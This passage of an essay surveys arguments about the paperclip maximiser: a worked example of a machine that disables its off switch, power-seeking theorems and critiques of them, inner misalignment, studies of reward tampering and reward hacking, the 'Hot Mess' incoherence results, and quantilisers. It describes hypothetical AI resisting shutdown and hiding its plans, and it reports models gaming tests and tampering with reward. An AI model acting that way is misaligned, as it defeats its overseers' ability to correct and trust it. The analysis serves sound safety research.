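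Over a period of 1,000 days, however, the machine would give up as much as 900 days' output to get rid of the switch. Even if nine attempts in ten failed and the owners responded to each failure by shutting the machine down immediately, an attempt would yield 99,500 clips on average, slightly more than leaving the switch alone. The owners could remove the incentive by rarely using the switch, but the chance of their using it on any given day would have to fall to about one in 100,000, and the switch would then give them very little control.

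The calculation works without any fear of death or dislike of the owners, but the machine does need to know about the switch, plan weeks ahead and compare its plans only by how many clips they would produce. If the owners always replaced the machine immediately with an identical one, it would have no reason to object to a shutdown.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The calculation assumes a particular goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what one can prove without knowing the goal. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model with a finite number of states, in which the agent's actions move it from one state to another and each state gives a reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. When γ is close to 1, it values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

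They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward that the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and cannot affect it. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there for ever, so its power is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states takes the better of two draws, which averages 2/3.

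The theorem concerns what is best for "most" reward functions, in a special sense of the word. Suppose a machine can take one path to shutdown or another to a workshop, where it can settle in either of two states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these three final states. A machine that maximises its long-run average reward goes to the state with a reward of 3. That state is shutdown in two of the six assignments and one of the workshop states in the other four.

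Turner and colleagues generalise this count. They start with any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If the options along one path include a relabelled copy of the options along another, then, under some further conditions on how the paths connect, at least as many reassignments favour the first path as favour the second. In Pac-Man, death leads to one frozen screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes within reach. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

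This theorem is proved only for agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can observe completely. It also counts every reassignment equally, although, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers try to choose good rewards and some reassignments are much more likely than others. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the result to agents that fall slightly short of optimal.

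In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to this way of counting states. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states where the machine only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the workshop still has two, then 1,000 of every 1,002 reassignments send the machine to Dreamland. If a defender of the theorem accepts this, designers have an easy way to remove the danger. If the defender replies that a sensible machine would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states does not reliably predict what the machine would do, and the argument about shutdown loses its support.

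It's hard to see a good answer to this objection, because the count of states depends on how finely somebody chose to divide up the world. But the objection doesn't affect the calculation about the switch, which counts clips. A machine whose goal is to make as many clips as possible over 1,000 days has a reason to disable its switch even if Turner and colleagues' theorem has no practical use. The theorem matters for the much broader claim that almost any goal would give a machine the same reason.

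### From useful to catastrophic

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom says that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad and Gallow both reject this inference. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow isn't trying to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law.

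An argument for catastrophe needs a third and much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people seek some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad examines two leading defences of the claim, an informal argument and a theorem by Turner and colleagues, and argues that neither establishes it.

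The machine with the switch gains 896,000 clips over 1,000 days by disabling it. If the machine also values leaving the switch alone, and values that more than 896,000 clips, it won't disable it. But over 10,000 days the gain is nearly 9.9 million clips, and a scruple worth less than that would no longer stop it. Thorstad calls a similar problem "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. A scruple holds over any length of time if it is an absolute prohibition, or if the agent wants only a limited amount of what it values. Most people's scruples seem to work in one of these ways, and Thorstad sees no good argument that an advanced AI's would not.

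Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this. GPT-4o's answer was no, on the ground that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what a far more capable agent would do, but it does show that a badly worded instruction need not become a system's only goal.

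### Goals drawn at random

Gallow tests the thesis more formally, using a hypothetical superintelligent agent that assigns a value to every complete way the world might go, including its own actions. Gallow draws these values at random, independently of one another and with the same average. In any one-off choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one keeps it running and the other ends it.

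Some biases do appear when the agent has more options or later choices to consider. It leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards choices that open up further choices, and often towards keeping its present desires. To see why it tends to keep its desires, suppose it will later choose between a and b, and changing its desires would make it choose a for certain. If it keeps its present desires, it gets whichever of the two it now prefers. It is therefore comparing the better of two random values with a single random value. If all three come from the same distribution, the better of the two is higher than the single value two times in three.

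An agent can favour options that lead to further choices without wanting to survive. Gallow imagines a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, which kills the agent one time in six and otherwise offers the same choice again. Roulette opens up more possible choices, so an agent with random desires will tend to favour it. A bias towards an outcome also doesn't make that outcome likely. Somebody asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false.

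In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the claim that agents tend to keep their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail as a rational agent, since by then it no longer has the goal. They may be right about what rationality requires, but a machine whose goal is still to make paperclips would judge abandoning that goal to be a very bad way to achieve it.

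Gallow's main result has a similar limit. A random agent may like or dislike the act of disabling a switch, and across all possible agents these preferences cancel out the usefulness of staying on. A paperclip maximiser has no such preferences. Most random goals are also unlike anything a company would pay for, because customers want results in the world, and a machine without power can't deliver them. But if defenders of instrumental convergence appeal to the goals that companies are likely to give their machines, they can no longer claim that nearly any goal leads to gathering resources and resisting shutdown.

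### Whether the idea predicts anything

In the October LessWrong post *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026), who disclaims expertise, thinks people have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have yielded a real prediction, and suspects nobody can repair the definition. On the best reading Arepo can find, it describes AI behaviour poorly, including in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Arepo also counts it among the sweeping predictions people make before they have evidence, which Arepo thinks seldom come true.

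*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts, such as raising the probability of achieving it, do not support his conclusion about the dangers of AI.

Bostrom words his general thesis loosely, but some uses of it give definite predictions. "A wide range of final goals" and "a wide range of situations" could describe almost any record of behaviour, and he warns that convergent reasons do not make an agent's particular actions easy to predict. The calculation about the switch, however, gives a definite answer given the time horizon, the chance of shutdown and what disabling the switch would take. If that answer favours disabling the switch and the machine leaves it alone, that counts against the claim that the machine is maximising clips.

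Some defenders rely on a much weaker claim than "almost any goal". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, predicts in *The Problem* (2024) that humans will go extinct if anybody builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Its main claims include that such a system would very likely pursue goals, that they would very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. None of these claims requires a goal drawn at random. The institute also expects machines to go far beyond human ability, and a more capable machine could disable its off switch with fewer drawbacks. Gallow objects that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say that drawbacks shrink with intelligence without knowing what the agent wants. That is fair for an unknown goal, but the paperclip maximiser measures drawbacks in lost clips, and greater skill would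 reduce those losses.

According to Thorstad, Carlsmith argues only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. His premises are that people have strong incentives to build capable agents, and that safe agents are harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace adds that an agent with inconsistent preferences has an incentive to reform them, which is a reason to expect agents to become more goal-directed over time. Bostrom had been more cautious about this pressure, because an agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker but has little reason to correct those beliefs if it never expects to meet one.

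Thorstad replies to Carlsmith that nearly every system will be misaligned to some degree, and that most misalignment is trivial. A machine that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Carlsmith's argument depends on a system that cares far too little about human beings, or far too much about something else, and Thorstad finds no existing example that comes close. Gallow also wants less speculation and more study of which desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

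## The view that the wrong goal comes from training, not from the instruction

Gallow asks which desires AI systems are likely to have. Yudkowsky thinks the developers of an advanced system may not get to choose, because training can leave it with a goal quite different from the one they intended. In his version of the paperclip story, the system acquires its goal this way, without anyone asking for paperclips.

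Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the origin of the example in an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). As he remembers it, he was replying to somebody who thought that people shouldn't stand in the way of things smarter than themselves, since whatever those things created would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky answered that an AI might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. As other people repeated the example, it became a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe.

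He thinks the factory version is wrong about where the first general AI will come from and what it will be told to do. He expects it to come from a laboratory that set out to build one, not to arise by accident, and says the people who work there are "not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips, make money or end all war. He worries that the machine will do something else because it is technically difficult to get an AI to have a particular goal, keep it and act on it in the real world. Paperclips stand for any result that would be worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective".

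Wiki editors later renamed the example to fit this reading. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for technical research, describes a **squiggle maximiser**, an AI that fills the universe with molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. According to its historical note, many readers had thought the story was about an AI instructed to make paperclips.

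The squiggles are tiny because, if every object of the right shape scores one point, a maximiser scores highest by making the smallest object that still counts. A steel paperclip weighs about a gram. A structure of 1,000 carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ grams, so a gram of carbon would make roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ of them. But the argument doesn't depend on size, since a squiggle as big as a planet would be just as pointless.

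### Outer and inner misalignment

**Outer misalignment** means the stated objective is wrong. Wiener's bottle factory and the factory town that counted only clips are examples. **Inner misalignment** means the goal a system learns differs from the stated objective, which may be perfect.

Training can produce the wrong goal even when the objective is perfect. Suppose a factory trains a machine to sort clips. The machine scores a point for every sound clip it keeps and loses a point for every defective one, which is exactly what the owner wants. The training batch holds 5,000 sound clips, all from a new press that gives them rounded ends, and 5,000 defective ones, all from an old press that leaves the ends square. A machine that has learned to keep sound clips and a second that has learned to keep clips with rounded ends both score 5,000. Training changes a machine's settings only in response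 to its score, and the score is the same for both. When the new press wears out and starts making brittle clips with rounded ends, the second machine keeps them all.

The owner could have prevented this by adding 100 defective clips with rounded ends to the batch. The second machine would then have scored only 4,900, and training would have pushed it away from judging clips by their ends. But the owner would have had to think beforehand of the clips' ends, weight, colour, position on the belt and anything else that happened to correlate with soundness in that batch.

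A sorting machine can only choose among the clips on the belt, but a capable agent that had learned to value rounded ends could make whatever had the most of them, which might not be clips at all. A modest error in what a system learns could therefore lead it to make squiggles.

### Contraception, ice cream and sucralose

Human evolution is the standard evidence that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Over a very long time, natural selection favoured traits that left more surviving offspring, yet few people want to leave as many descendants as possible. People want sex, affection and children to varying degrees. These desires used to lead to offspring fairly reliably, but people now use contraception.

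Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, rely on this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they use it against the natural assumption that developers who keep selecting AIs for friendly responses will end up with friendly AIs. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a liking for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos. The small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large once technology gave them more options. Soares expects that the helpfulness of today's AIs probably won't carry over to the future for a similar reason.

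Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the book's claim more cautiously, saying that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing that natural selection or training produced it. Its examples include sucralose, which is probably the nearest thing in human life to a squiggle. Sweetness used to be a sign of sugar, which supplied energy. Chemists later found a molecule that tastes hundreds of times sweeter than sugar but supplies practically no energy, and people deliberately add it to their drinks. Someone who knew only that selection had favoured well-fed people would not have predicted this.

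### Whether evolution is a good guide to training

The main reply is that developers control training, whereas nobody controlled human evolution. A post responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives its alternative in its title, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's internal settings in small steps that each reduce its errors. Developers choose the training data. They can look for cases where the goal they want and a likely substitute would lead to different behaviour, and penalise the substitute, as the factory owner could have done with the rounded ends. Natural selection could not act against a taste for sucralose before sucralose existed. Dog breeders could select for friendliness, and most dogs are friendly.

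This seems right but incomplete, and it makes human evolution look like a poor guide to how often training will fail. But breeders who gave pugs flat faces because people liked them also gave them trouble breathing, since nobody was selecting for healthy airways. Control over the process helps with the features that somebody thinks to check. The dispute is then about how well developers can list the ways a system might pass its tests for the wrong reason.

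*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a blog post that partly agrees with the book's conclusion, rejects the analogy for several other reasons. One is that people aren't as badly "misaligned" with evolution as the argument assumes. Natural selection spreads traits, and copying DNA matters only as a means to that. An animal that filled its cells with spare copies of its genome would be no fitter. Most people want there to be future people who resemble them, which is roughly what selection favours. A commenter replied that the number of babies is easy to measure, and that humanity is doing far better than chance but far worse than it could. Whether that counts as aligned depends on what one was hoping for. A developer might be content with an AI that was mostly honest, but the worry about extreme optimisation is that being mostly aligned may not be enough.

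A stronger objection is that natural selection acts on genomes, which only influence how a brain grows, while training adjusts the network itself. It may be impossible to write an abstract goal into DNA so that every adult holds it whatever their upbringing. If so, evolution's failure to do it is very weak evidence that developers will fail too. The nearest equivalent in AI, which nobody attempts, would be trying to fix a system's goals by choosing only the general layout of its network and a few settings for the training run.

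Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ in this way and think it makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their book, they point out that the human genome has only 3 billion bases, or about 750 megabytes, so selection had to favour simple solutions. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and a compact way to build a creature that looks like a good friend is to build one that actually cares about its friends. By comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 1,000 times the size of the genome. A model that large can store an enormous number of patterns of friendly conversation without caring about anyone, much as one can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

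Both sides start from the narrow channel between genes and brains but draw different conclusions. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the narrowness is why evolution failed to instil its criterion as a goal, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is why people ended up with real affection and honesty. These claims are compatible because they concern different things one might want from a mind. A wider channel lets developers specify far more, but it helps them only if their data distinguishes a system that cares about people from one that has learned how caring people talk. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent still leans towards simpler solutions, which would help developers if caring turned out to be simpler to learn than a thorough imitation of it. Evidence about hominids cannot settle whether it is.

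The best argument in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* is that direct evidence about trained systems should count for more than a broad analogy. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, but it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war in Ukraine from that fact when there are reports from the war itself. In 2005 the analogy with evolution may have been the best available guide to how trained systems would behave, but researchers can now test much more directly whether training makes models pursue reward for its own sake. Soares's junk-food example partly answers this argument. A study of human diets before processed food would have given very reassuring results, and a system's behaviour today may likewise be a poor guide to its behaviour once it has many more options. But researchers can test that too, by training a model in one setting and moving it to another.

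*The Evolution Argument Sucks* grants the analogy one modest point, that a process selecting for some criterion can produce something whose goals are not to satisfy that criterion. A commenter on the post thought the real argument needs no biology. If all you know about a complicated system is that it scored well in training, you don't know how it did so, and you can't say much about what it will do in unfamiliar conditions without studying it further. The sorting machine is an example of such a system.

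### Two ideas under one name

When the editors renamed the wiki entry, a commenter in its discussion objected that the paperclip maximiser and the squiggle maximiser are different ideas. The commenter said nearly everybody understands the paperclip maximiser as an AI that does what its makers literally asked for, so it isn't an example of a squiggle maximiser. They added that even if both ideas came from the same remark, the original speaker doesn't control what the phrase means now. Another commenter agreed. They thought the paperclip story was a good way to introduce newcomers to the subject, but that the squiggle maximiser was a theory about what an AI would eventually do, and they had seen no argument for it.

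The historical case for the renaming is also thin. Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 contains nothing about molecules or training. He remembers an earlier message with the molecular version, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have produced it publicly. The Alignment Forum entry used to state as fact that inner misalignment was the original lesson. Its editors have since reworded it to attribute the claim to Yudkowsky.

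The new name also conflates where a goal comes from with what satisfies it best. A badly chosen objective can lead to tiny shapes too. The entry itself gives Yudkowsky's 2008 example of an AI whose final goal is to increase the number of smiles, as a proxy for happiness, and which tiles the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. And a system could accidentally acquire, during training, the goal of making ordinary office paperclips. Yudkowsky's formal definition, which LessWrong keeps in a separate entry under the old name, doesn't specify how the machine got its goal. That seems the sensible use of the term, because the machine has the same reasons to disable its off switch either way.

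The commenter who wanted an argument for squiggles was right that one was missing. "Randomly rolled" can't mean random in Gallow's sense, because an agent with goals that are random in that sense has no general reason to avoid shutdown. A squiggle maximiser, by contrast, always prefers more squiggles. Anyone arguing from inner misalignment to catastrophe therefore needs a reason to expect training to produce goals that always favour more of something, not merely unintended goals. The evolution analogy gives only mixed support. People's desires are not what selection favoured, but most of them have limits, and even someone who loves ice cream eventually stops eating it.

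### Where the mistake lies

The two versions also differ in where the mistake occurs. In Bostrom's, programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, whether or not they mentioned paperclips explicitly. An investigator could find the faulty part and ask who wrote it and whether a competent colleague would have caught the error.

In Yudkowsky's version, nobody wrote the goal the system ends up pursuing, and the stated objective might be flawless. The fault lies in using a training method that cannot set goals reliably, so the people who chose the method and went ahead are more to blame than whoever drafted the objective. A pharmacist who writes down the right dose but weighs it on scales that often stick has made a different kind of mistake from one who writes down the wrong dose, and a worse one if somebody had pointed out the problem with the scales.

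Developers can't easily claim to have been surprised, since Yudkowsky and others have been publishing this warning for years, though developers can reply that they had good reasons to doubt it. If the breeding analogy is right, an investigator can examine the decision to go ahead and also how people chose the training data and decided which tests were enough. Those choices can be careless even when nobody chose the goal. Whether anyone is to blame depends on what a person must know or intend to deserve blame.

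## The view that AI systems are not maximisers and need not be built as maximisers

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree about where the machine's goal comes from, but both describe a machine that pursues one goal as far as it can. Many researchers doubt that AI systems work like this. Some expect a capable system to understand what people meant, or expect its makers to catch a bad one in testing. Others have measured how current systems fail and found more incoherent behaviour than consistent pursuit of a goal. Still others accept that a maximiser would be dangerous and try to design systems that don't maximise.

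### Understanding what people meant

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), calls the paperclip story self-refuting because its AI is clever enough to turn any matter into paperclips, yet makes an elementary mistake about what its owners wanted. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals, so a machine without these abilities wouldn't be intelligent enough to be dangerous.

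However, the story still works if the machine understands what its owners meant. A tax adviser may know exactly what a legislature meant a tax relief for, and use that knowledge to claim it for something else. A paperclip maximiser could likewise predict perfectly how its owners would react to its plans, and would use that knowledge mainly to hide the plans from them. Understanding what people want makes a machine safer only if the machine also aims at it. Pinker supplies this premise in the same article, when he argues that clever robots would have no reason to enslave anybody: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." If he is right, a machine can also be smart without wanting what people meant.

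His objection is stronger when applied to chatbots. People give a chatbot most of its tasks in ordinary language, so its grasp of language determines which task it takes on, and its training rewards it for following instructions as people intend them. Its understanding and its aims therefore develop together, at least to some degree.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a different objection in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022). She reads Bostrom's argument as assuming that a machine could become superintelligent without any goals of its own and then be given one. Mitchell replies that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports this, and that human intelligence depends on people's goals, values, sense of self and social surroundings. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals too, through something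 like an upbringing.

If Mitchell is right, nobody will ever give a superintelligence a final goal by typing "make paperclips" into it. But Yudkowsky also thinks developers can't simply insert a goal, and that worries him. Goals that develop during a long training process might be humane or very strange, and Mitchell's argument gives no reason to expect humane ones unless the training resembles a child's upbringing.

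### Habits in place of a goal

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, argued in a 2022 essay on the website TurnTrout that the many AI systems developers train by reward do not necessarily want reward. The essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", holds that this training strengthens whatever computations led to a high score, and that the network need not contain any idea of reward.

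One of Mitchell's examples fits this description. A programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into the furniture, so he rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever its front bumper hit something. It learned to drive backwards all the time. This habit earned points, but we can describe it completely without supposing that the machine wanted points.

Turner defines a **reward optimiser** as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. Suppose a machine that was trained with a point for each paperclip it made can either press a button that adds a million points or make more clips from a coil of wire for no points. A reward optimiser would press the button, while a machine with a habit of making clips would choose the wire. A paperclip maximiser would also choose the wire, so this test can rule out a desire for reward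 but not a dangerous goal.

In a later post on TurnTrout, Turner cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gradually nudged a version of its model Claude towards modifying its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner distinguishes this tampering from ordinary reward hacking, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. Such shortcuts are common in leading models, but they don't show that a model cares about its score. They do count against Pinker's argument, because a model that can devise the shortcut has very probably understood the request.

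Turner has since withdrawn one of the essay's arguments, that a network would form its goals before it had any concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before their reward training begins, so reward training could strengthen an existing tendency. Turner now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than they seemed in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. The 8 cases in 33,000 are also weak evidence about newer models that have had far more reward training.

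Even if Turner is right, a system could still pick up some other harmful goal during training, such as making squiggles. The argument is stronger against the idea that training by reward naturally produces a system that always pursues more of one thing, because there is no obvious reason for habits learned in many different situations to combine into a single goal without limit.

### Testing before trust

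In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker also predicted that roboticists would build in safeguards with the same common sense that went into table saws and cars. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They imagine somebody telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the clips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well, so an over-literal system should fail long before it controls anything that matters.

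Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence that carelessness is bad for business. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the industry on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They also think a system trained to pursue a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world.

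"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero, although research might settle the question. It compares this risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones resolved the doubt.

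Testing works well against a robot that steals paperclips, because the theft is easy to see and happens early. It works less well against a fault that the tests don't reveal, like the one in the sorting machine that judged clips by their rounded ends. It may not work at all against a system that behaves well only while people are checking. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AIs to help detect deception. They may be right, but that doesn't show that developers will solve the problem in time.

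Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss a case in which market pressure arguably failed, that of social media recommendation systems. People blame these systems for many social ills, but it is extremely hard to trace a particular harm to them, and the research remains inconclusive. They seem a closer comparison for a misspecified objective than cars. Engineers learn from a car crash that something is wrong, but a system that maximises viewing time may pass every test its owner sets, because the owner is testing for viewing time.

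Others dispute the wider claim that AI is a normal technology. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. According to *AI is not normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually.

*Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) separates the question of whether AI agents could become powerful enough to disempower humanity from the question of whether they would be motivated to do it. Much of the case for AI as a normal technology concerns the first question, because it relies on people keeping control over important decisions. Someone could find that case convincing and still agree that if people lost control, much would depend on what the systems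 were motivated to do.

### Inconsistent failures

Narayanan and Kapoor also helped write a paper, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), on how to measure whether AI agents can be trusted with a task. It proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. An agent that gets 90 tasks in 100 right may fail the same ten every time or a different ten each time; a paperclip maximiser would go wrong in the same direction every time.

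Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure is more common. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely its results scatter around their average. The total error is the bias squared plus the variance. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error, and ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a machine is meant to cut wire into 100-millimetre lengths. If it always cuts 103, its bias is 3 and its variance is 0, so its error is 9 and its incoherence is 0. If it cuts 97 half the time and 103 the other half, its bias is 0 and its variance is 9, so its error is still 9 but its incoherence is 1. The first machine resembles a system that pursues the wrong goal, while the second is what the researchers call a hot mess.

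Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They generally ran each item at least 30 times per model. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were much less consistent with one another, although about as accurate. The researchers take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

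The effect of a model's size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were no more consistent and perhaps slightly less so. Another experiment used small networks trained to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a curve step by step. As they grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

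*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post by RobertM, objects to the paper's definition of incoherence. Under that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever goes wrong. RobertM also thinks the results on model size, taken together, lean towards larger models being more consistent. In the comments, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and revised their summary. But they defended the finding about longer tasks as extremely robust, and argued that inconsistent errors would still be better than consistent ones. That seems right for the danger at issue, because a system that pursued a different goal on every run would struggle to carry out a long plan against its owners.

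*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the Anthropic paper's main experiment doesn't settle its conclusion. Questions that take longer are usually harder, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing answers to the same question avoids that problem, but a model may reason for longer because it is already unsure, in which case the long reasoning is a symptom of its uncertainty. One of Hägele and colleagues' results fits this explanation. When they deliberately allowed more reasoning, errors became slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4.

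The choice of tasks limits the finding more seriously. Each task had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives were not meaningfully misspecified for them. They worry that if an objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve, because a more capable model is better at achieving whatever objective it was trained on. Bostrom's programmers specified their objective badly, so the evidence counts mainly against Yudkowsky's version of the story, in which a system steadily pursues a goal that nobody trained it to have. Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on reward hacking and misspecified goals has become relatively more important.

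### Settling for enough

Even if today's systems are not maximisers, somebody could build one, by accident or because it performs better. Some researchers therefore want to limit how hard a system searches, so that a mistake in its goal does less damage. One simple way is **satisficing**, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. For example, the owner of the clip factory would ask for a million clips and no more.

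In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom objected that a limited goal doesn't necessarily limit the effort. Like the machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips, a machine that only had to make enough of them could keep checking its count to make success slightly more certain. It would still be maximising the probability that it had made enough, though no longer the number of clips.

The owner could apply the limit to the plan instead, and have the machine accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of producing a million clips. It would then have no reason to recount for ever. This sacrifices some performance, since the machine may settle for 99 per cent when 99.9 would have been just as easy. More seriously, the rule excludes only plans that are too unlikely to succeed, so it allows both renting a workshop for a month and seizing every steelworks on Earth. The machine's choice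 between them depends on which it happens to consider first. It might even build a second machine that maximises clips, since that would very probably deliver the million.

### Choosing from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that does disfavour extreme plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with the example of a maximiser whose task is to make money on the stock market, and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the **quantiliser**, starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same position. It ranks them by how well they meet the objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how common each ordinarily is.

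Suppose there are 10,000 equally common plans for raising clip production. One is disastrous and causes a harm of 1, and the rest cause none. Picking a plan at random would cause an expected harm of 0.0001. Suppose also that the disastrous plan scores highest, because the objective leaves out whatever makes it disastrous. A maximiser always chooses that plan. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it chooses the disastrous one only one time in 100, and the expected harm is 0.01.

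No arrangement of the scores could make this result worse. When the quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q, each remaining action becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every discarded action becomes impossible. No action is ever more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. As long as harm is never negative, this gives

expected harm ≤ ordinary expected harm ÷ q

The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful or what their objective has left out. The limit also holds when the errors in the objective are heavy-tailed.

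*Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilisers on LessWrong, explains that the method trades some capability for safety and that designers can adjust the fraction. The table shows this trade-off when the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the expected harm from an ordinary plan is 0.0001.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score of the chosen plan | Most expected harm possible |
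|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 |

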